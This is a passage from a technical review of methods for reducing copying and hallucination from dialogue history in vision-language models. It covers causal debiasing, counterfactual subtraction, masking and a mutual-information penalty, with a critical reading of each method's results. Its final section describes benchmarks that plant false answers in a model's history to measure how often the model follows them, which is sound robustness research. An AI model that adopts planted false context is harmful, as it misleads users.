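| Hidden dictionary | Yes | 72.65 | 73.63 | 50.18 |

The version without relevance scores added less than 2 points. Training LF to predict the scores with plain regression, which Qi and colleagues don't consider a proper use of their principle, added more than 10. NDCG is computed from the same kind of score, so training on relevance scores directly targets the metric. Qi and colleagues reply that they derived their losses from the causal formula. These losses did beat plain regression by 3 to 5 points, but that is less than half of the gain from regression itself.

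Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned their own models on relevance scores without any causal adjustment, and NDCG rose by an average of 11.7 points. Their image-only model rose from 59.94 to 70.82. It had no history to copy from, so less copying can't explain its gain.

The hidden dictionary also partly restores the direct link from history to answer that the other principle removes. The model uses the history to decide how much weight each of the 100 vectors gets, and the result feeds directly into the answer scores. This link is much narrower than the original, but it could still pass on simple biases such as a preference for "yes". With the preference adjustment in place, cutting the original link added only 0.5 to 1.4 points of NDCG.

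### Questions that need the history

By the two counts described earlier, people need the history as well as the image to answer between 11% and 19% of VisDial questions. For example, "Are they in pots?" makes sense only after a turn about plants, and "About how many?" follows a turn about skiers. If the history were deleted altogether, a model would have to guess the answers to such questions.

Qi and colleagues can reply that their graph keeps the arrow from the history to the question. A model may use the earlier turns to work out what "they" means, as long as those turns don't also feed directly into the answer. Their experiments follow this only in part. In LF and RvA, the history could still guide which parts of the image the model attended to. In HCIAE and CoAtt, they blocked that guidance too, so HCIAE seems not to have used the history at all. NDCG rose least for HCIAE and most for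 LF and RvA, which is consistent with the reply, but the four models differ in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the idea more directly by building models that differed in where the history came in.

| Where the history comes in | NDCG | MRR |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 59.94 | 59.67 |
| It refines the question | 60.17 | 64.36 |
| The model first matches it to the image | 62.44 | 61.25 |
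| The model adds it at the end | 60.27 | 64.33 |

The model that used the history only to refine the question scored almost exactly the same as the one that added it at the end. If high MRR indicates the shortcut, as Qi and colleagues believe, then the shortcut works just as well when the history enters only through the question.

This is a serious problem for the argument from the graph. The arrow from history to question is meant to represent a person writing "he" because of an earlier turn, but in a network it represents a calculation that mixes the history into the question's vector. That vector can carry the word "sink" or the answerer's habits as easily as the meaning of "he", so history can still influence the answer through the question after the direct input is deleted. Matching the history to the image first looks more promising, since it gave the highest NDCG of the four with only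 a small rise in MRR. Agarwal and colleagues also found that on questions that need the history, models that combined it early with the question or the image did better than the one that added it at the end.

Kim and colleagues trained an image-only model together with one that also used the dialogue history, and added the two models' scores for each candidate answer. During training, they randomly left out the second model's scores for a quarter of the examples, so that the image-only model would learn to rank the candidates alone. They also hid up to three earlier turns at random, but never the caption. A combination of such models came third on NDCG in the 2019 challenge, with a better balance between NDCG and the other metrics. Kim and colleagues didn't count copied words, so the effect on copying is unknown.

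*Making History Matter* (2019) describes the opposite strategy, which replaces an answer in the history with a wrong one that the model chose, then trains the model according to how much better it does with the true history. This makes the model more sensitive to earlier answers, which helps when "they" refers to plants mentioned in an earlier turn but hurts when the earlier answer is false or irrelevant to the question.

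### Subtracting what the question alone predicts

Another approach keeps every input and corrects the final scores. *Counterfactual VQA* (Niu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) applied it to single questions about images, where models often guess from the question. For example, a model shown a photograph of green bananas and asked their colour may answer "yellow" because most bananas in its training data were yellow.

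Earlier methods trained a separate network to absorb guesses made from the question alone, then discarded it before testing. Niu and colleagues object that this also discards useful information, such as the fact that a question beginning "what color" needs a colour as its answer. They keep the question-only network and measure how much the image changes its prediction.

Their system has three parts, which score each answer from the question alone (*z*<sub>q</sub>), from the image alone (*z*<sub>v</sub>) and from both together (*z*<sub>k</sub>). The version with the best results combines them as

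$$Z = \ln \sigma(z_q + z_v + z_k), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Next comes the counterfactual: what would the score have been if the model had received the question but no image? Since the network can't process a missing image, a learned constant *c* takes the place of both *z*<sub>v</sub> and *z*<sub>k</sub>. Let *Z*<sub>full</sub> be the score with both inputs, *Z*<sub>question</sub> the score with the question alone and *Z*<sub>none</sub> the score with neither. Then

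$$\begin{aligned} \text{total effect} &= Z_{\text{full}} - Z_{\text{none}} \\ \text{direct effect of the question} &= Z_{\text{question}} - Z_{\text{none}} \\ \text{what remains} &= Z_{\text{full}} - Z_{\text{question}} \end{aligned}$$

The model gives the answer for which the last quantity is largest. The table shows the calculation for the banana question, using invented scores with *z*<sub>v</sub> = 0 for every answer and *c* = 0.5.

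| Answer | *z*<sub>q</sub> | *z*<sub>k</sub> | *Z*<sub>full</sub> | *Z*<sub>question</sub> | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 3 | 0 | −0.049 | −0.018 | −0.030 |
| green | 1 | 1.8 | −0.059 | −0.127 | 0.068 |
| tennis | −3 | 0 | −3.049 | −2.127 | −0.922 |

Before the subtraction, "yellow" ranks first by a small margin. Afterwards, "green" ranks first because it is the only answer that the image made more likely. "Tennis" stays last, so the model has kept the information that the question asks for a colour.

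The result depends heavily on the constant *c*. With *c* = −0.5, the same scores leave 0.97 for "tennis" and 0.63 for "green", so the model would give an absurd answer. Niu and colleagues therefore adjust *c* during training so that the question-only predictions are about as spread out as the full ones.

They tested the method on VQA-CP v2, whose common answers differ between training and testing, and on the ordinary VQA v2 dataset.

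| Model | VQA-CP v2 | Yes/no | Number | Other | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 39.74 | 42.27 | 11.93 | 46.05 | 63.48 |
| UpDn with subtraction | 53.55 | 91.15 | 13.03 | 44.97 | 63.54 |
| S-MRL | 38.46 | 42.85 | 12.81 | 43.20 | 63.10 |
| S-MRL with subtraction | 55.05 | 90.61 | 21.50 | 45.61 | 60.94 |

Part of the gain comes from training the three parts together. UpDn scored 47.29 when it was trained this way but tested without the question-only part, so the subtraction itself added about 6 points. Almost all of the improvement was on yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 42% to 91%. A method can do well on VQA-CP v2 just by avoiding the answers that were common in training, and this is probably easiest when there are only two answers. The increase is therefore weak evidence that the model got better at using the image.

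Niu and colleagues didn't measure copying, and their models choose from a fixed list of answers. Applying their idea to copying in dialogue would mean taking the full model's predictions and subtracting those of a text-only model, which sees just the question and the history. This would also remove useful copying. In the earlier example about the woman in the kitchen, the name Ana appears only in the text, so the text-only model would predict it as confidently as the full model, and the subtraction would cancel it.

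### Why subtraction breaks sentences

Subtraction is harder when a model has to write a sentence. *CE-VDG* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to AVSD out of concern that models were guessing the answer from the question. When a question in the dataset asks for a number, the answer is "one" 75.5% of the time and "two" 22.1% of the time. Asked how many times a man sneezed, a biased model answered "he sneezed one time in total" when the correct number was four.

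Subtracting the question-only model's probabilities from the full model's can produce broken words, because a token is often only part of a word. If a model has written "he" as the start of "hello", the next token is almost certainly "llo", whatever is in the video. Suppose the full model gives "llo" a probability of 0.95 and the question-only model gives it 0.94, a difference of 0.01. A wrong token with probabilities of 0.03 and 0.001 has a difference of 0.029, so it is chosen instead of "llo". The same thing can happen with whole words that grammar makes predictable, such as "of" after "a couple".

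Liu and colleagues therefore moved the comparison from the answer to the training loss. They first train a question-only model. They then train the main model, which also receives *M*, the video, sound and history, with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + 0.01\,[\,\mathrm{Ent}(A \mid Q, M) - \mathrm{Ent}(A \mid Q)\,]$$

The part in brackets equals −*I*(*A*; *M* | *Q*), the negative of the information that *M* provides about the answer once the question is known. Lowering the loss should therefore make the main model rely more on *M*. Because the method treats the history as evidence, it does not discourage copying from the history.

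The design also seems to have a flaw. The question-only model stays frozen while the main model trains, so its entropy, Ent(*A* | *Q*), is constant. Unless the code differs from the published formula, the question-only model therefore has no effect on how training adjusts the main model. The remaining term only gives a small reward for confident predictions, whether or not they rely on the video.

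The results fit this reading. Liu and colleagues gave the second model different inputs, including everything except the question, and CIDEr stayed between 1.004 and 1.015, compared with 0.987 without the extra loss. An alternative loss, which as written only increases the weight of the ordinary loss by 1%, reached 0.998, so some of these differences may be variation between training runs. Some other systems showed larger gains, such as from 0.804 to 0.972 for NLM, but these compare a competition score with the score from a new training run.

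Liu and colleagues did not measure copying either, but one of their failure cases illustrates it. When asked "what is he wearing besides a red shirt?", the model answered "he is wearing a red shirt and red pants", although the man's trousers were black. The version without the extra loss also repeated "a red shirt" from the question, but followed it with "blue jeans".

### Masking the parts that matter

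Le, Chen and Hoi (2021), in *C^3*, train a model to notice when relevant evidence is missing. Take the reference answer "he walks toward the back of the living room". The method has four steps:

1. A parser finds the objects and people in the answer ("he") and the actions ("walks toward").
2. For the history, another program finds earlier words that refer to the same person, such as "his" in "his hand". Masking these words gives a counterfactual history, without the relevant information. Masking references to other objects gives a factual history, which keeps it.
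3. For the video, the method does the same with time, using labels that show when each action happens. The counterfactual video lacks the moments when the man walks, and the factual video lacks only other moments.
4. The model processes the original and both altered versions. A contrastive loss pulls its internal vectors for the original and the factual version together, and pushes the original and the counterfactual version apart.

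If *z* is the vector for the original, *z*<sup>+</sup> for the factual version and *z*<sup>−</sup> for the counterfactual one, the loss at one position in the answer is

$$L = -\ln \frac{e^{\cos(z,\,z^+)}}{e^{\cos(z,\,z^+)} + e^{\cos(z,\,z^-)}}$$

With similarities of 0.9 and 0.5, the loss is about 0.51. If training lowers the similarity to the counterfactual version from 0.5 to −0.5, the loss drops to 0.22. Le and colleagues apply the loss only where the model has just received a relevant word, because most other words in the answer don't depend on what they masked.

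The factual history is the part most relevant to copying because it trains the model to keep the same internal state when irrelevant objects disappear from the earlier turns. This is close to the invariance that the tests in the previous section measure. A model that had learned this well should not mention an unrelated sink. The counterfactual history trains the model to depend more on the earlier words that refer to the people and things in the answer. The method therefore makes the use of history more selective, whereas Qi and colleagues tried to reduce it.

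Le and colleagues added the method to MTN, one of the AVSD systems discussed earlier, and gave the model no caption. CIDEr rose from 0.996 to 1.029 with the altered histories and to 1.040 with the altered videos. Masking random words in the history lowered CIDEr to 0.957, so the choice of words mattered. The method can't use every example, because many answers contain no clear action or refer to nothing in an earlier turn. Of the 76,590 training answers, only 18,397 had usable histories and 28,163 had usable videos.

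They reported only overlap scores, which their own tests show are a poor measure of whether a model uses the evidence. On a set of harder validation questions, the original MTN had a CIDEr score of 0.779. The score fell to 0.733 without the video, 0.724 without the history, and 0.693 without either. Since a model can keep 89% of its score using only the question, a gain of 3% or 4% could easily come from better phrasing. Counting the irrelevant history words in the answers before and after the training would have been much more informative.

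### Newer versions of the same ideas

Researchers have since applied these ideas to larger vision-language models, mostly outside dialogue. Wu, Huang and Wu (2025), in *Beyond Spurious Signals*, use subtraction to detect sarcasm and sentiment in posts with pictures. They don't subtract the prediction from the whole text. Instead, they mask its main content and subtract what the model predicts from the leftover context, then do the same for the image:

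$$\tilde{p} = p_0 - \alpha\,p_{\text{image}} - \beta\,p_{\text{text}}$$

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is the ordinary prediction, and *α* and *β* are weights chosen on validation data. This is a sensible way to avoid losing useful information, provided the program can separate the main content from the rest.

The gains on sarcasm detection were small. Subtraction raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned Qwen2-VL from 86.74% to 87.68% and required three runs of the model for each post. A fuller system, which also trains on the masked examples and decides which posts to correct, reached 88.42%, but it left 499 of the 569 posts that needed correction unchanged. Perfect choices would have raised accuracy to 92.40%, but making them requires knowing the right label. Because the output is a single label, these results can't show whether subtraction damages sentences or reduces copying in generated text.

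*Causal Debiasing for Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) reuses the dictionary of Qi and colleagues, with one entry for each candidate answer. Because the dictionary contains only text, it could lead the model to ignore the image, so the method adds mismatched examples and a penalty to counter this. *CFPO* (2026) describes a way to train vision-language models to reason by comparing each prediction with a second one, made after weakening the internal signal from the most important parts of the image. The second prediction shows what the model would write from its language prior. This comparison is cleaner than using a separate question-only network because both predictions come from the same model, but the method targets guessing without the image, not copying from earlier turns.

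*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test of removing history, and it used text assistants. It took conversations in which a user reveals a task bit by bit, replaced every assistant reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write its final answer again. Across five models and six kinds of task, the average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577. Replacing the replies with equally long filler had nearly the same effect, so the gain didn't come from shorter conversations.

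The average change is small because large changes in both directions partly cancel out. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because the models don't always give the same answer twice. The average score rose by 0.223 on function-calling tasks and fell by 0.133 on coding tasks, where the earlier replies probably contained useful work. DeepSeek V3.2's overall score fell by 0.149.

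Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. On average, 31.5% of the replacements in a conversation helped, 10.8% did harm and 57.6% made no difference. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation barely predicted whether replacing it would help. They didn't check whether the final answers had copied from the replies, so the harmful original replies may have misled the model in other ways, such as through a wrong assumption early on.

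Another experiment, on Qwen3-14B, was meant to separate an earlier reply's direct influence on the final answer from its indirect influence through the text in between. Some runs blocked attention to the earlier reply only from the words of the final answer, while others blocked it from all later text. The results differed between tasks and did not consistently show which route matters more.

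## Training against a model that never sees the question

Yoon and colleagues keep the dialogue history in the input but try to train the model to rely on it less. Their Text Hallucination Mitigating framework, or THAM, first trains a model that never sees the question and so can do little more than reuse likely words from the history. It then trains the dialogue model, penalizing it when its internal vectors resemble those of the first model. The penalty slightly raised word-overlap scores on all five systems they tried, but they did not count how much the systems copied before and after.

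They also considered generating extra training examples or rewriting the reference answers. They decided against both because generated examples add limited variety and rewritten answers can be contrived or needlessly elaborate.

### Three models and a subtraction

The framework trains three models to predict the next word of the same reference answers from different inputs.

| Model | Video | History and caption | Question | Answer so far |
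|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Question-blind model | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Plain language model | No | No | No | Yes |

The response model is an ordinary dialogue system, here built on T5, a Google language model. The paper's formula also gives the question-blind model the video, but leaving the video out worked better, so the final version receives only the dialogue history and the answer so far.

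Suppose the caption mentions a woman with a laptop, the question is "What is she holding at the end?" and the answer so far is "she is holding a". The question-blind model will probably predict "laptop". The plain language model can predict little more than that a noun or an adjective comes next. Only the response model has the question and the video, which it needs to answer correctly that she is holding a carton of milk.

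Each model has an encoder, which turns the input into vectors, and a decoder, which writes the answer from them. The framework compares the encoders' vectors at the last word written so far. Each vector is a list of 768 numbers. If *F* is the response model's vector, the penalty compares it with

$$G = F_{\text{blind}} - F_{\text{plain}}$$

Yoon and colleagues subtract the plain language model's vector so that the penalty doesn't harm the response model's grammar. The question-blind model has learned to write correct sentences as well as to copy, and the response model also has to write correct sentences. Penalizing everything the two models have in common would penalize the response model for predicting a noun after "a". The plain language model has learned grammar but has no history to copy from, so Yoon and colleagues treat what remains after the subtraction as pure copying.

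### Estimating what two vectors share

The penalty is the mutual information between *F* and *G*, or how much easier one vector is to guess from the other. Another way to write it compares real pairs, where *F* and *G* come from the same point in the same answer, with shuffled pairs, where they come from different answers:

$$I(F;G) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\left[\ln \frac{p(f,g)}{p(f)\,p(g)}\right]$$

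The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average. If the two vectors are unrelated, real pairs look just like shuffled ones and the result is zero.

Nobody knows these probabilities for vectors of 768 numbers, so the framework relies on an inequality by the mathematicians Donsker and Varadhan. It holds for any function *T* that gives each pair a score, as long as the averages are finite:

$$I(F;G) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[T(f,g)] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\left[e^{T(f,g)}\right]$$

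We can prove the inequality by multiplying the probability of each shuffled pair by *e*<sup>T</sup> and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. The gap between the two sides is then the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the real pairs to this new distribution, which measures how much the two distributions differ and is never negative. The two sides are equal when *T* is the logarithm of the ratio in the first formula plus any constant, as *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) explains.

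In a small example, each vector is replaced with a single yes or no. Both values are equally common and the two models agree 90% of the time, so the true mutual information is 0.368 nats.

| Score when they agree | Score when they differ | Right-hand side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.280 |
| 2.197 | 0 | 0.368 |

A better scoring function therefore gives a higher estimate, up to the true value. *Mutual Information Neural Estimation* (Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) uses a neural network as the scoring function and trains it to maximise the right-hand side. The paper proves that, with a suitable network and enough data, the estimate gets as close to the true value as desired. In tests on pairs of 20-dimensional variables, the method was clearly more accurate than an older one based on distances between neighbouring points.

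### The training procedure

With *θ* for the parameters of the response model and *φ* for those of the scoring network, the full objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; L_{\text{answer}}(\theta) + 0.01\, I_\phi(F;G)$$

where *L*<sub>answer</sub> is the ordinary loss on the reference answer. Training has two stages:

1. Train the response model, the question-blind model and the plain language model separately.
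2. Freeze the last two. For each batch of eight examples, run all three models and compute *F* and *G*.
3. Match each *F* with its own *G* to get real pairs, and with a *G* from another example to get shuffled pairs.
4. Adjust the scoring network to raise the estimate of mutual information.
5. Adjust the response model to lower the answer loss plus 0.01 times the estimate.
6. Alternate between steps 4 and 5 from one pass through the data to the next, for up to 20 passes. Keep the version with the lowest loss on the validation data.

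The two networks are trained against each other. The scoring network learns to detect any sign that *F* and *G* belong together, and the response model learns to remove those signs. After training, only the response model is needed to answer questions.

The weight of 0.01 gives this term only a small influence on training. Reducing the estimate by one nat lowers the total loss by only 0.01, while the validation loss ended at about 0.284. Yoon and colleagues did not search for the best settings, so it is unclear how much the results depend on this weight.

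### Small gains on five systems

The table shows CIDEr scores on the test sets of the seventh and eighth Dialog System Technology Challenges (DSTC7 and DSTC8).

| System | DSTC7 | DSTC7 with penalty | DSTC8 | DSTC8 with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition baseline | 0.733 | 0.762 | | |
| MTN | 1.249 | 1.265 | 1.043 | 1.079 |
| SCGA | 1.193 | 1.214 | 1.113 | 1.169 |
| GPT-2 system | 1.308 | 1.331 | 1.240 | 1.287 |
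| T5 system | 1.311 | 1.335 | 1.263 | 1.304 |

MTN's scores on DSTC7 use one reference answer per question instead of six. For the T5 system, BLEU-4 also rose from 0.461 to 0.468 on DSTC7 and from 0.445 to 0.455 on DSTC8. Its CIDEr gains were 1.8% and 3.2%, respectively.

Gains this small could easily be chance in a single comparison, but every score rose in all nine, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The T5 scores with the penalty are also averages over five training runs, although Yoon and colleagues don't report how much the runs varied.

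A more serious problem is that the response model with the penalty goes through a second stage of training, and the paper doesn't specify whether the T5 system without the penalty got the same extra training. Running the second stage with the penalty's weight set to zero would separate the effect of the penalty from that of the extra training. For the GPT-2 system, the scores without the penalty are identical to those its developers published, so that comparison may be between an old result and a new training run.

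Changing the input to the model that never sees the question provides further evidence. These scores are for the T5 system with the penalty, on the DSTC7 validation data with one reference answer per question.

| Input to the second model, besides the answer so far | BLEU-1 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| History | 0.324 | 1.513 |
| Video and history | 0.309 | 1.482 |
| Question | 0.289 | 1.329 |
| History and question | 0.279 | 1.306 |
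| Video | 0.275 | 1.215 |

All five versions have a penalty and a second stage, so extra training can't explain the differences between them. The results clearly depend on what the second model has learned, and in the two best versions it sees the history but not the question. This is the paper's best evidence that the penalty acts on something specific to the history.

The table doesn't include a score without a penalty. *HEAR* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a later paper with the same lead author, reports a CIDEr score of 1.367 for the T5 system alone on the same validation data. Compared with that, the penalty raises the score with a history-based model and lowers it with the other three. But the gain would then be 0.146, six times the gain on the DSTC7 test set. Training settings differ between the two papers, so the validation scores may not be comparable.

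### Copying from the question

Yoon and colleagues attribute the question-only version's poor result to some AVSD answers being easy to infer from the question alone. Reusing the question's words helps with those answers, so penalizing that reuse discourages useful behavior.

The explanation is plausible, but it implies a limit on what the framework can do. In the version with the best scores, the blind model never receives the question, so it can't learn to copy the question's text, and the penalty doesn't directly reduce that kind of text hallucination. A model trained this way could still turn "is he wearing glasses?" into "yes he is wearing glasses" without using the video.

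An earlier experiment that made copying easier found a similar difference between the question and the history. In *Multimodal Transformer with Pointer Network for the DSTC8 AVSD Challenge*, Le and Chen (2020) gave MTN a separate mechanism for copying words from chosen parts of the input and evaluated it on the DSTC7 test set.

| Text the model could copy from | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| None | 1.120 |
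| Earlier turns | 1.061 |
| Question | 1.143 |
| Video summary | 1.155 |
| Video summary and question | 1.189 |

Copying from earlier turns lowered the score, and copying from the question raised it. Le and Chen treat the video summary as separate from the earlier turns, while the history in THAM includes a caption that summarises the video, which makes the two harder to compare. THAM may therefore discourage helpful copying from the caption along with harmful copying from earlier answers. Yoon and colleagues didn't test a question-blind model that had the earlier turns without the caption.

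### Higher scores without less copying

Le and Chen's results also show why a higher CIDEr score is poor evidence that a model copies less. Building copying into their network raised the score by 0.069, almost three times the gain from the penalty in the T5 system on the same test set. With copying built in, their text-only model scored 1.185 and the version with video scored 1.189. Le and Chen attribute the small difference to scoring by similarity with the reference, which rewards improvements to the language side of the model.

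HEAR, which does not penalize copying, improved the same T5 system more than THAM did, raising CIDEr from 1.311 to 1.376 on DSTC7 and from 1.263 to 1.359 on DSTC8. It estimates how likely a question is to be about sound, then strengthens the sound features and weakens the video features accordingly. It also trains the model to reconstruct missing pieces of the soundtrack.

The system with the higher CIDEr score can even be the worse one. In *Uncovering Hidden Connections*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared their system, ISR, with Video-LLaVA, a general video-language model that they fine-tuned on AVSD. They also had ChatGPT judge whether each answer meant the same as the reference.

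| Test set | System | CIDEr | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSTC7 | ISR | 1.344 | 52.8% |
| | Video-LLaVA | 1.199 | 50.3% |
| DSTC8 | ISR | 1.288 | 51.8% |
| | Video-LLaVA | 1.142 | 52.3% |

On DSTC8, ISR scored 0.146 higher in CIDEr but had slightly fewer answers judged correct. The penalty added 0.041 on that test set.

The direct evidence on copying is the two answers discussed earlier, the improved one about clothes and the copied one about noise. A much better test would be to change an object in the history and compare the answers with and without the penalty.

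### Lowering an estimate

The penalty also has a mathematical weakness, which is that the scoring network gives only a lower bound on the mutual information. A low value can mean that *F* and *G* share little, or that the scoring network has failed to detect what they share. The second possibility matters more than usual here because the response model is trained to lower this value.

In the yes-or-no example, suppose the scoring function has reached its best values, 2.197 for agreement and 0 otherwise, and then stays fixed for a while. The response model could swap the meanings of yes and no in its own vector. The two models would then agree only 10% of the time, and the estimate would fall from 0.368 to −1.39. The true mutual information would still be 0.368, because anyone who knew about the swap could guess one value from the other just as well as before. Once the scoring function adapted,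 the estimate would recover, and the response model could swap again.

The alternation in THAM is meant to prevent this, but the scoring network has to keep up with a much larger network that changes throughout training. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, argue that lower bounds are unsuitable for minimising mutual information and propose an upper bound instead:

$$I(F;G) \le \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\ln p(g \mid f)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}[\ln p(g \mid f)]$$

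In the yes-or-no example, the right-hand side is 0.879, far above the true 0.368, but pushing it down to 0.1 would guarantee that the two values share at most 0.1 nats. The guarantee requires knowing *p*(*g* | *f*), the probability of one vector given the other. When a network only approximates this probability, the bound can fail too, although Cheng and colleagues prove that it holds if the approximation is good enough.

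*Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) describes a setting where researchers want a lower bound. When they estimate how much information a communication channel can carry, a lower bound means that the true capacity is at least as high as the estimate. For a penalty on copying, the useful guarantee would be that the true value is no higher than the estimate.

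The estimate may also be noisy. According to *A Reverse Jensen Inequality Result with Application to Mutual Information Estimation* (2021), the variance of this type of estimator grows exponentially with the true mutual information. THAM computes its estimate from batches of only eight examples, though each example supplies a pair of vectors for every word of the answer.

Minimising the lower bound can still be useful. Belghazi and colleagues used it to limit how much information a network kept about images of handwritten digits, and the error rate fell from 1.38% to 1.01%. This supports the method, but a digit classifier has no text to copy, which suggests that THAM's gains may also come from discarding unnecessary detail in general rather than from copying less.

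### Does the subtraction isolate copying?

Subtracting the plain language model's vector from the question-blind model's vector removes grammar only if both models store grammar in the same way and copying adds to it. Suppose a vector has two numbers, and the question-blind model uses the first for grammar and the second for copying, giving the vector (1, 1). If the plain language model also stores grammar in the first position, its vector is (1, 0) and the difference is (0, 1), which is pure copying. If the plain language model stores grammar in the second position instead, its vector is (0, 1) and the difference is (1, 0), which keeps the grammar and removes the copying.

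Separately trained networks have no general reason to store the same information at the same positions in their vectors. Models that start from the same pretrained weights may do so to some extent, and Yoon and colleagues present some evidence that these models do. For 512 validation samples, they plotted the value at one position of *F* against the value at the same position of the question-blind model's vector. The two values were correlated before the subtraction and uncorrelated after it.

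They conclude that the subtraction properly removes grammatical knowledge. The plots support this only weakly, because they cover one of 768 positions and uncorrelated values can still depend on each other. The response model had also already trained with the penalty, which is meant to make *F* independent of *G*, so the penalty could explain the lack of correlation whatever *G* contains.

A stronger result is that the answer loss and the estimated mutual information both fell and levelled off during training with the subtraction, but without it, lowering the mutual information kept the answer loss from converging. Yoon and colleagues think the penalty was then removing grammatical information that the response model needed. The subtraction is clearly necessary for the method to work, but this result doesn't show what it removes. Subtracting an unrelated model's vector instead would show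 whether the plain language model matters or whether any change that weakens the link between the two vectors would work.

Even a perfect subtraction would leave useful copying in *G*. In the earlier example of Ana, the question-blind model may well predict her name after "her name is". The response model should predict it too, so the two models' vectors should share that information. The penalty discourages this sharing because it cannot distinguish the name from an irrelevant detail such as the laptop.

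The answer loss protects the name, since the loss increases whenever the response model fails to predict a reference word. With a weight of 0.01, this protection is probably strong enough. The same loss also protects a copying habit wherever copying predicts the reference answers well, which is how the model learned the habit. A larger weight would more strongly discourage both the copying habit and the use of the name.

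### Questions about sound

In the noise example, the reference answer mentioned a woman eating. Discouraging a model from copying doesn't give it the information it needs to produce a better answer.

In *HEAR*, Yoon and colleagues found that training systems with or without sound made very little difference to their scores. The systems did noticeably worse on questions about sound, giving what the researchers call "deaf responses". One system, for example, dismissed people talking as background noise.

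The same paper contains the only human ratings of THAM in these studies. Eleven people rated answers to 50 questions about sound on a scale of 1 to 3.

| System | Meaning | Grammar | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 system | 1.81 | 2.16 | 2.41 |
| THAM | 2.15 | 2.24 | 2.58 |
| HEAR | 2.41 | 2.35 | 2.62 |
| Human reference answers | 2.86 | 2.76 | 2.81 |

THAM's lead over the GPT-2 system is largest for meaning, which is encouraging because less copying should help there. But THAM also uses a different language model, T5, so the lead may not be due to the penalty alone. The evaluation did not include the T5 system without the penalty, which would have separated the two effects.

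### Later work and the standing of AVSD

No other group seems to have published a replication of THAM's gains, and follow-up work took different approaches. HEAR builds on the T5 system without adding THAM's penalty. Zhang and colleagues describe THAM among earlier work, but their results table includes only the T5 system without the penalty and leaves out THAM, whose published CIDEr of 1.304 on DSTC8 is higher than their own system's 1.288. CE-VDG, which moved subtraction into the training loss, also uses mutual information, but it tries to increase what the model takes from the video and the history together.

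*M2K-VDG* (2024) describes another framework for reducing hallucination in video dialogue. It observes that different models go wrong at different important words, which it calls anchor tokens, so its framework adapts to each model. THAM adapts in a different way, since its scoring network keeps changing with the response model, but it applies the same pressure at every word of the answer, including "the" and "is".

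AVSD remained in use. *V^2Dial* (Abdessaied, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2025) presents one model for conversations about both images and videos. The paper calls AVSD and VisDial "widely used" and reports new best results on both datasets, with and without training on them. Newer benchmarks for conversations about video now exist alongside AVSD.

It also remained a weak test of video understanding. *End-to-End Multimodal Representation Learning for Video Dialog* (2022) describes the main trend in the field as modest improvement from adding visual features. A later release for the tenth challenge, DSTC10, labeled the part of the video that supports each answer, which could help researchers check whether a model used the right evidence. But *Grounding is All You Need?* (2024) explains that the test set for that release was unpublished, so it used DSTC7 and DSTC8 for its comparison instead.

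## When earlier answers in an image dialogue are wrong

Vision-language models answer questions about images in text. In a conversation, the model writes the earlier answers itself, and some of them will be wrong. Since 2024, researchers have inserted false answers into the dialogue history to measure how much they affect later ones. In one test, a small open model got more than 80% of the questions it could answer without any history wrong once the false answers were added. The most effective remedy so far uses a second image model to check the earlier answers, then reduces the dialogue model's attention to those that don't fit the image.

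### One question with three histories

The clearest test is to ask a model the same question about the same image with no history, with a factual history and with a wrong history. A model that relied only on the image would get the same score each time. If the history contains an answer, a model that relied only on the text would score close to 100% with the factual history and close to 0% with the wrong one.

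Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, used this design for MMHalSnowball, a benchmark of 4,973 questions about photographs. They made the wrong histories with ChatGPT:

1. ChatGPT rewrites a question and its correct answer as a statement, such as "The color of the trousers is blue".
2. It replaces the answer with a false one, perhaps "green", and changes the statement to match.
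3. It writes a detailed description of the image that includes the false statement. A further check discards descriptions that don't contradict the correct answer or don't support the false one.
4. The researchers insert the description as the model's own reply to a request to describe the image, then ask the question.

*Support-Guided Triadic Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation in Multimodal Dialogue with LVLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on these questions. The model answered 71.00% correctly with no history, 88.74% with a factual history and 14.72% with a wrong one. These results are much closer to the text-only pattern than to the image-only one. The factual history contains the answer, so the rise to 88.74% isn't evidence that the model used the image better.

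The extra text alone can't explain the drop in accuracy. Zhong and colleagues found that an unrelated question and answer lowered LLaVA's accuracy only from 71.24% to 65.35%. Of the questions LLaVA answered correctly without history, it switched to the description's false answer on 78.21% and no longer answered correctly on 81.29%, so nearly all the new errors matched the planted statement. A 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA did no better, but GPT-4V, the only commercial model in the study, switched on 23.30% of the questions it had answered correctly without history. It sometimes corrected the false description before answering.

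Planted errors might be more or less convincing than a model's real mistakes. In a smaller preliminary study, the researchers asked models about mistakes the models had made in their own descriptions. The models repeated the mistake in more than 59% of their answers, even though they answered the same questions correctly when asked separately.

### How other benchmarks build their histories

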